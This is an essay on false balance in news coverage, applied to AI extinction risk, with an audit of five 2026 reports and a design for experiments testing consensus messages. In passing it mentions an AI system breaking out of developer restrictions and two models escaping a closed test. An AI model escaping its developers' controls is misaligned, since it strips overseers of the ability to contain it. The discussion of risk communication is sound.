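Of the 340 stories that dealt with the cause of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that it is entirely natural. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff thought came closest to the science. About 6% emphasised doubt about the human contribution, and 6% left the doubters out. In one balanced story from 1995, the Washington Post reported the worries of the president of the Maldives, then an astrophysicist at a weather forecasting firm's prediction that the theory of man-made warming would probably prove to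 be the biggest scientific gaffe of the century.

Most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasised the human contribution. That changed around 1990, as a small group of sceptics became prominent and politicians overtook scientists as the most quoted sources. By 2005 and 2006, the same papers were no longer far out of line with the scientific consensus, according to a follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff described in Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* The 53% therefore describes a particular period and shouldn't be quoted as a fact about the press today.

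Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 stories about what to do and found that 78% gave similar attention to cautious and urgent measures. They counted this as a failure too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers misreported the science, but objects that the study confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is fair, and it matters even more for AI. Most AI researchers wanted more safety research in 2023 but were split over whether progress should slow down, so an article could be right to balance views on slowing down but wrong to do the same for safety research.

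### What balanced articles do to readers

Experiments can test whether balanced articles mislead readers, which counting articles can't do. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly gave 327 people one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two presented only one side, and the last was about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which a balanced article also made readers less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

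These readers had little else to go on, so they reasonably inferred that experts disagreed. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether seeing exact numbers would prevent this mistake. About 400 Americans each saw how a panel of leading economists had responded to one of four statements. Some saw only the percentages. Others also saw short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and knew that Koehler had chosen one from each side.

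Koehler asked how likely two economists picked at random would be to share an opinion. The percentages give the right answer, which for the carbon tax is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two economists share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
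| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

On the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who saw the two comments perceived much less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On wages and automation, where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

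In three similar experiments, people estimated films' overall scores from counts of good, mixed and bad reviews. Adding one quotation each from the best and worst reviews made it harder to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones (d = 0.29 to 0.59). The effect was largest when people had to rate each quotation, which forced them to read it. Newspaper readers may well pay more attention to a lively quotation than to a percentage, so the effect could be larger outside the laboratory.

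Koehler suggests several explanations but did not test them. One is that people often forget to allow for how an example was chosen. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even when they knew the interviewer had picked an unusually cruel one. Readers may also take two opposing comments as a sign of two equal camps. The effect doesn't appear in every study. Koehler cites an experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which including a disagreeing expert did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers.

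### Whether saying where most experts stand repairs the damage

Weight-of-evidence reporting is now official policy at some broadcasters. The BBC's governing body told journalists in 2014 to make clear where the weight of scientific agreement lies, and the American network NPR has a similar rule. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, tested the idea in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, whether or not the contrarian had any expertise and even when a mainstream view appeared beside it. But people who then read a statement about the broader consensus showed no drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. Imundo and Rapp recommend such statements in Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) as a way to include fringe views without making a settled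 question look open.

This can be consistent with Koehler's finding that percentages did not cancel the effect of the quotations, because the two studies made different comparisons. Suppose a reader thinks that 70% of experts agree. Two opposing quotations would lower that estimate to 60%, a consensus statement would raise it to 90%, and both together would put it at 80%. The statement has then more than offset the quotations relative to the reader's starting point, but the estimate is still ten points lower than it would be with the statement alone.

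False balance is harder to correct in television debates. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people mock debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. The debates had either three guests on each side or five supporters of the vaccine against one denier. Outnumbering the denier did not detectably protect viewers' attitudes to the vaccine, even when all the guests spoke. Warning viewers beforehand about how false balance misleads people did help. Schmid and colleagues caution that this may hold only for highly educated people such as students.

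### What balance would be false on AI

AI researchers in 2023 were about as divided as the economists were on the minimum wage. On the general question in the AI Impacts survey, two researchers picked at random would give answers in the same band (below 5%, 5% to just under 10%, or 10% and above) only 36% of the time. The figure depends on the choice of bands, but it suggests quoting one worried researcher and one sceptic would not make the field look much more divided than it is.

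An article that quotes only two experts, one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and one who puts it at zero, can mislead readers by leaving out the many researchers who think that AI probably won't cause extinction but that the risk is far too large to ignore.

False balance in the original sense is still possible on narrower questions. For example, OpenAI has disclosed a case of an AI system breaking out of its developer's restrictions, so an article that pairs someone who says this happens with someone who says it can't would misrepresent the evidence. An article can also make the opposite mistake by presenting a disputed claim, such as extinction within ten years, as what "AI experts" believe.

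### The two complaints about AI coverage

Some critics say the press inflates a fear held by few experts and neglects the harm AI does now. O'Donovan and colleagues hold a version of this view. Other critics say reporters treat a common concern among researchers as a fringe belief or as marketing for AI companies.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An AI model summarised the negative effects of AI that each article mentioned, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal risks, legal risks, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking, and ahead of environmental risks.

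So extinction did not crowd out other harms in those years, at least by number of mentions. But the method gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a passing remark in a business article. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so the results may not hold for newspapers that charge for access. The count also stops almost two years before September 2026, when extinction was suddenly much bigger news.

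The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analyses 31,252 articles from 115 outlets in six countries. As in the larger study, economic, social and environmental harms were the most common. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also reported these harms most, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on criminals and other malicious users. A reader's idea of what experts fear may therefore depend on which outlets they follow. The two studies use the same news database and cover the same period, so the second hardly counts as independent confirmation. Neither study counted which experts the articles quoted, which would be the most direct way to tell whether reporters favour one camp.

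The claim that few experts share the fear is weaker than the claim about neglect. The 38% of surveyed researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance are a minority, but too many to call a fringe. However, their question had no deadline, while Hubinger's forecast was for the next decade, so nobody knows how many of them would agree with it. A reporter shouldn't cite the 38% as support for that forecast.

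The suspicion that these warnings are marketing also deserves a place in the story. Axios answers it by pointing out that leading figures had given similar warnings for years. This is a good reply to the idea that Anthropic invented the fear to help its share sale, but two of the three people Axios cites, Amodei and Elon Musk, run AI businesses. The surveys are a better reply, since most conference authors have no stake in Anthropic. A financial interest is a good reason to look for people without one who hold the same view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

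### Five reports on the September warnings

A small audit shows how these problems arise. Axios published its article in the week of Coxon's resignation. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, followed two weeks later. For three other articles, the audit covers only the headline and the summary or opening lines, which are all that many people see in a news feed. These articles are *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), and *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (CNA, 2026).

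| Report | Experts | Spread of opinion | Probabilities | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano, plus estimates from Hinton, Musk and Amodei | 10% to 25%, "sometimes far higher", with no sceptic and no survey | Four named estimates, of which only Hubinger's has both a clear outcome and a date | Mentions Anthropic's share sale and Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board, but not Musk's AI business |
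| ABC News (the dispute, nuclear war and biological weapons) | A sceptic, Coxon and a report by the research organisation RAND | "Some" and "many", with no shares | None | Gives the sceptic's employer and role at OpenAI |
| Chivers (headline and opening) | Coxon | None | None | Names Coxon's former employers |
| Brown (headline and summary) | "Some researchers" | None | "Could", with the death of the whole species as the outcome and "within the decade" as the date | Says that the warnings come from the AI industry |
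| CNA (headline and summary) | "AI leaders" and one unnamed expert | None | None | None |

Everyone Axios quotes is alarmed. A reader could easily conclude that experts' estimates start at 10%, but the median researcher in 2023 gave 5%. The article is much better on interests.

ABC News quotes a sceptic, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council. He calls the arguments "sci-fi" and says they help AI companies recruit, but the quotation only suggests a motive for the warnings and gives no reason to think they are false. Readers learn more when the article takes the scenarios one at a time than when it sets a believer against a scoffer. On nuclear war, for example, it reports RAND's finding that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, and that this could change if countries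 give AI a part in launch decisions.

The headlines lose important details. Chivers' headline attributes "gambling with our lives" to researchers in general, although the phrase was Coxon's. The plural is defensible because others had endorsed the warning by then, but the headline doesn't indicate how many. In Brown's summary, "within the decade" could mean by 2030 or within ten years, the same ambiguity that led Shendruk to change Hubinger's deadline. CNA's headline is about a call for a slowdown, which readers could take as a sign that AI leaders agree about extinction.

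Three of the five reports draw on Coxon, and readers may count them as three separate warnings. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when several articles took it from a single source as when the articles drew on several independent sources. A reporter who writes "Coxon, whose post began this week's debate" helps readers see that they have read this warning before.

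Five reports are far too few to represent the press, but they suggest that both complaints can be fair. One article quotes only alarmed experts, and another gives early prominence to a sceptic who questions the companies' motives.

### A procedure for reporters

The following steps rely on the experiments above, none of which was about AI, and on the problems in the audit.

1. Divide the claim into parts. Whether current systems evade restrictions is a question of evidence. How capable future systems will be, whether people could control them and whether a loss of control would kill everyone are mostly matters of judgement. Tell readers which is which.
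2. Give the spread of opinion from a survey, with its date and question. In Koehler's experiment it made no difference to perceived agreement whether the numbers came before or after the quotations.
3. Give each side's best reason. An insult or a guess about motives doesn't help readers judge the claim.
4. Attach an outcome and a date to every probability, or say that the expert gave none.
5. Disclose interests on both sides. Sceptics can have shares, grants and reputations at stake too.
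6. Include people from the middle. A reporter with room for five researchers could match the 2023 survey by choosing two who put the risk below 5%, one between 5% and 10%, and two at 10% or more.
7. Avoid debates between one believer and one sceptic. Koehler suspects that a filmed argument distorts opinion more than written comments do, and Schmid and colleagues found that extra guests didn't help. If a debate has to go ahead, the presenter should first explain that the producers chose the guests because they disagree.

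The order of quotations may also matter. People in Koehler's experiment were more willing to base policy on the economists' views when the economist who agreed with the statement was quoted first. A news organisation that often covers AI could vary which side it quotes first.

Here is an invented paragraph of the usual balanced kind:

> Experts are split over whether AI will wipe out humanity. "There's a 50% chance we all die," said Dr A, who recently left a leading AI company. But Professor B called the fears science fiction. "It's just software," B said. "We can always switch it off."

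"Split" suggests two equal camps, A's estimate has no date, and neither expert gives much of a reason. Rewritten by the procedure, it might read:

> AI researchers disagree widely about whether AI could cause human extinction. In an October 2023 survey, 2,704 of them estimated the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. Of every 100, 42 put the chance below 5%, 20 put it between 5% and 10%, and 38 put it at 10% or higher. Dr A, who left an AI company this year and still owns shares in it, puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 50%. Dr A points to the two OpenAI models that broke out of a closed test in July, and expects more capable systems to be harder to contain. Professor B, who advises another AI company, puts the chance below 1%, arguing that an AI would have to overcome many separate defences and that people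 would learn from its early failures. The July break-out is a fact, but whether people could stop a far more capable system is still a matter of judgement that no test has settled.

The new version is more than three times as long, which many editors won't accept. They could cut A's and B's estimates but keep their reasons, because two people's estimates add very little to those of 2,704 people.

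## Testing a message before using it

Without experiments that compare messages about AI extinction risk, a communicator who wants to know which wording works will have to test it rather than guess. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports that predictions of how climate sceptics would react to news articles differed from their actual reactions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* includes a test on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme and jobs and children were the most effective. But that test compared topics, not ways of reporting expert opinion.

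### Five groups

The test would assign participants at random to five groups.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No message | A passage of similar length about a survey of dentists |
| Median | "The median researcher put the chance at 5%." |
| Share above a threshold | "Of every 100 researchers, 38 put the chance at 10% or higher." |
| Full distribution | "Of every 100 researchers, 42 put the chance below 5%, 20 put it between 5% and 10%, and 38 put it at 10% or higher." |
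| Agreement on seriousness | "Of every 100 researchers, 70 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority." |

All four messages use AI Impacts' 2023 survey and begin with its date and who answered it. Those that mention a chance specify that it is the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

The researchers could also vary the level of agreement they report. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read that 63% did. Researchers could do this for AI without telling anyone a falsehood, because 58 of every 100 researchers put the chance at 5% or higher and 38 put it at 10% or higher.

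People in the no-message group will already have heard about extinction. By September 2026, Axios was reporting that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. The test therefore measures what a message adds to what people already know from the news. A message may add less than it would have in 2023, since Većkalov and colleagues found that the 97% climate message corrected more misperceptions among people who were less familiar with it.

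### What to ask afterwards

| Outcome | Example question |
|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | Of every 100 AI researchers, how many would put the chance at 10% or higher? |
| Own belief | What do you think the chance is? |
| Worry | How worried are you about this, from 1 to 7? |
| Policy support | Should the government limit how fast companies develop more powerful AI? |
| Trust | How much do you trust AI researchers to describe the risks honestly? |
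| Comprehension | Which of these statements matches what you read? |

The policy question should be one that divides people. Tschötschel's *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?* reports that these messages had almost no effect, mainly because Germans were already well informed and supportive. A question about independent safety standards for AI companies would have the same problem in the United States, where 86% already support such standards.

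Trust is worth measuring because a message can raise it in some people and lower it in others, as a climate consensus message did in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*.

The comprehension question should catch readers who confuse a share of experts with a probability. After the message about 38 researchers, the options could be:

- 38% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or higher.
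- The researchers put the chance at 38%.
- 10% of the researchers think it will happen.
- Don't know.

The analysis should include people who choose a wrong answer and report how many there were, because excluding them would bias the test. If a message confuses a third of its readers, removing them leaves an unusually careful group to compare with everyone in the no-message group.

All five groups should answer the other questions in the same format. When AI Impacts tested arguments about AI risk, people gave different probabilities depending on whether they used a text box, a slider or buttons, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Without a question about perceived consensus, a result can be impossible to interpret. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that messages about public agreement on climate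 change had little effect in several countries, but its results didn't show whether people had disbelieved the figure or had believed it and not cared. Another study, of 219 Brazilians, showed that the message did raise perceived agreement, by about 11 points.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose each group contains *n* people. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). A 5% two-sided test counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test (80% *power*), the true effect *d* must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. So *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to

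*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*².

The table applies this to effects from climate and similar research. The top two come from *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* and the others from Većkalov and colleagues.

| Outcome | Effect size | People per group | People in five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.55 | 52 | 260 |
| Belief | 0.12 | 1,090 | 5,450 |
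| Worry | 0.05 | 6,280 | 31,400 |
| Policy support | 0.02 | 39,250 | 196,250 |

Because the formula squares the effect size, detecting an effect about a fifth as large takes about 21 times as many people. A study with 52 people per group would detect a true effect of 0.12 on belief only about 9% of the time. The result would be significant only if the measured effect was at least 0.38, so when the study did detect the effect, it would exaggerate it at least threefold. Usually the study would find "no significant change in belief", which readers could easily mistake for evidence that the message doesn't change belief.

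Even much bigger studies can miss small effects. In the experiment behind *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, the consensus message raised perceived consensus by about 20 points but had no notable effect on most other climate beliefs. With 338 to 392 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.2, so it would probably have missed one of 0.12.

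Choosing between messages requires even more people. If one message changes belief by 0.12 and another by 0.06, showing that the first is better takes about 4,360 people in each group. Testing four messages against the no-message group also creates four chances of a false positive. A common correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by four, raises the number needed to detect an effect of 0.12 from 1,090 to about 1,550 people in each group.

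The climate figures may not apply to AI, because a figure for AI researchers could raise some people's estimates and lower others'. It is safer to plan the test around the smallest effect that would matter. An effect of 0.10, for example, would raise support for a policy from 50% to about 54%. Detecting it takes 1,570 people per group, or 7,850 in all, not many more than the 6,301 in the American climate experiment of 2019.

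Asking the questions both before and after the message reduces the number of participants needed. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required number falls by 64%, so an effect of 0.12 needs about 390 people per group. But the early questions can change how people respond, as *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* found in a study of medicinal cannabis. People in all three of its groups also came to agree less that cannabis is an effective treatment, so anyone who examined one group alone could have thought the message had backfired. In the vaccination studies of *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, by contrast, the messages raised perceived consensus with or without early questions. A cautious researcher could ask the early questions of a random half of the participants and check whether the halves differ.

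### Repeating the number

A participant who reads "38" in a message and then types "38" as an answer may have changed their mind, remembered the number or tried to please the researcher. *Why the effectiveness of simple messages about the scientific consensus* argues that the usual experiments can't distinguish between these explanations and have therefore probably overestimated the effect of consensus messages. It supports this with a reanalysis and a new experiment on 2,414 people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria.

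In *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, Geiger, Većkalov and colleagues defend the messages by reanalysing data from 6,301 Americans and 7,000 people in 27 countries. Even under the extreme assumption that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please, the message reduced misperceptions compared with no message. People who answered exactly 97% also called the message more persuasive and changed their own beliefs slightly more than people who gave other numbers. Geiger and colleagues argue that the opposite should have happened if the 97% answers were mostly memory.

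The argument from the extreme assumption is stronger, though someone who vaguely remembers a high number and types 85 would still count as having learned something. The other argument deals well with memory but less well with the wish to please the researcher, which might lead a participant to repeat the 97%, call the message persuasive and report a change of belief. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to, because Geiger and colleagues conclude that memory and the wish to please can't explain the whole effect, which could be true even if earlier experiments overestimated it.

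A test of a message about AI risk can better separate comprehension from belief by asking two questions. "What did the survey find?" tests memory and comprehension, while "What do you think AI researchers in general believe?" comes closer to testing belief. A person can reasonably answer the two differently, since they may doubt that the survey represents the field. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* (Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2016) reports that 65% of the Americans shown a survey of climate scientists doubted that it represented all scientists who knew the subject.

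Researchers can also hide the purpose of the test. Participants in the experiment on misinformation thought they would get one of 20 media topics at random, but they all got climate change.

Measuring behaviour is better still, because people have to give something up. Deryugina and Shurchkov entered participants in a draw for $50 prizes and asked how much of a prize they would give to an energy-efficiency charity. Seeing the survey figures raised participants' belief in human-caused warming by about 5 points but had no detectable effect on donations. A test of a message about AI risk could let participants choose between donating to a charity that works on AI safety and one that doesn't.

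The best model for testing a message is a Czech study, *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022). In a survey of 9,650 doctors, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, but when 2,101 Czech adults guessed that share, their most common answer was 50%. A random half of the adults saw charts of the doctors' answers. About four months later, the share who said they had been vaccinated was roughly 4 percentage points higher in that half than in the other. To check that people weren't just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, a separate organisation asked the same people about vaccination in an unrelated survey. Only two people who had reported being vaccinated contradicted themselves, one in each group.

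### Whether the effect lasts

Most experiments measure a message's effect within minutes, but a campaign needs the effect to last for weeks or months. In a follow-up to the large American experiment, about 40% of the message's effect remained after 26 days, according to a summary of *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*.

Deryugina and Shurchkov followed up with their participants after six months. Their estimates suggest that about half of the effect on belief remained, but only 747 of the original 1,300 people returned, too few to rule out that the effect had disappeared. They calculated that they would have needed about 2,600 people to confirm a lasting effect on the belief that warming is under way, and 5,200 to confirm one on the belief that humans cause it.

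Suppose the AI test starts with 1,570 people per group and 57% return a month later, leaving about 900 per group. If the initial effect on perceived consensus is 0.55 and 40% of it remains, detecting the remaining 0.22 takes about 320 people per group. But if the initial effect on belief is 0.12 and fades at the same rate, detecting what remains takes about 6,800 per group. The follow-up could therefore show whether people still know what researchers think, but probably not whether the message still affects their own beliefs.

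Repeating a message may make its effect last longer. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested a text that warned people about a misleading petition against the climate consensus. Among people who then read the petition, the text's effect on perceived consensus was 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect at 29 days was 0.48 for people who reread the text after 8 days, though the gain from rereading could have been due to chance. What people remembered was the best predictor of how long the effect lasted.

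In the Czech study, the effect on vaccination lasted until the end, almost nine months after people saw the charts. That is encouraging, but people stay vaccinated even if the belief behind their decision fades, whereas support for an AI policy could fade before anyone votes on it.

### When opponents reply

A message that works on its own may fail once critics answer it. In the experiment on misinformation, participants saw the 97% message, a petition denying the consensus, or both.

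| What people saw | Change in perceived consensus (points) |
|---|---|
| Neither | +0.4 |
| The 97% message | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The 97% message, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The message, a short warning about misleading tactics, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The message, a detailed rebuttal of the petition, then the petition | +12.7 |

Some counter-messages do less damage than the petition. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that a consensus message still raised perceived consensus when people also read a falsely balanced article. The petition may do more damage because it cites a competing number of scientists. But ordinary journalism can also undo earlier gains. The Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* reports that people who read articles casting doubt on climate science lost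 nearly all the gains from earlier science coverage.

The strongest replies to a message about AI extinction risk are true. A critic of the message about 38 researchers could point out that only 15% of those invited took the survey, or that forecasters with good records put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%. Warning people that such critics use misleading tactics would therefore be misleading. A fair test would show half of each group a true reply, and could check whether the original message keeps more of its effect if it admits the disagreement.

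Measuring how much the reply weakens a message requires comparing two differences, which takes four groups with twice as many people in each. If the reply completely removes an effect of 0.12, detecting this takes about 2,180 people per group. It would be sensible to test the reply only with the one or two messages that did best without it.

### Are readers closer to the truth?

A message can raise worry and support while leaving people with a worse idea of what experts think. To check for this, the test could ask participants to sort 100 researchers into three bands according to the chance they gave, then count how many are in the wrong band. The correct answer is 42 below 5%, 20 from 5% to just under 10%, and 38 at 10% or higher. Here are four invented readers:

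| What the reader saw | Below 5% | 5% to under 10% | 10% or higher | Researchers in the wrong band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 60 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Median | 10 | 80 | 10 | 60 |
| Full distribution | 45 | 20 | 35 | 3 |
| Agreement on seriousness | 15 | 15 | 70 | 32 |

The reader who saw the message about seriousness learned that 70 researchers wanted more safety research and assumed that the same 70 thought catastrophe fairly likely. That left this reader further from the truth than the one who saw no message. An ordinary test would still count the message as a success, because the reader may now be more worried and more willing to support regulation. The reader who saw the message about the median wrongly assumed that nearly all the researchers held the median view.

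A message that reports a share of researchers can also mislead people. Someone who reads "38" as a 38% chance of catastrophe may become very alarmed, which would make the message look persuasive because it was misunderstood. An accurate message can also look like a failure if people who had overestimated researchers' concern become less worried after reading it.

The score should be each person's error, averaged over the group. If the true number is 38 researchers, and half of a group guesses 8 while the other half guesses 68, the average guess is right even though everyone is wrong by 30. The group shown the full distribution has an unfair advantage because it has seen the answers. Asking again two weeks later helps reduce this advantage, as does asking about a threshold that none of the messages mentioned, such as how many researchers put the chance at 50% or higher.

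The report should give persuasion and accuracy together, for example:

People who read that 70% of researchers wanted more safety research were 6 percentage points more likely to support limits on AI development, but they put 32 of every 100 researchers in the wrong band, compared with 18 among people who read no message.

The researchers should decide before the test what to do with such a result. A sensible rule is to reject any message that leaves readers with less accurate beliefs than they would have had without it, however persuasive it is, because some of its effect may depend on a mistake that a critic could correct. They could then add the distribution to the message about seriousness and test the new version on people who haven't seen the old one.
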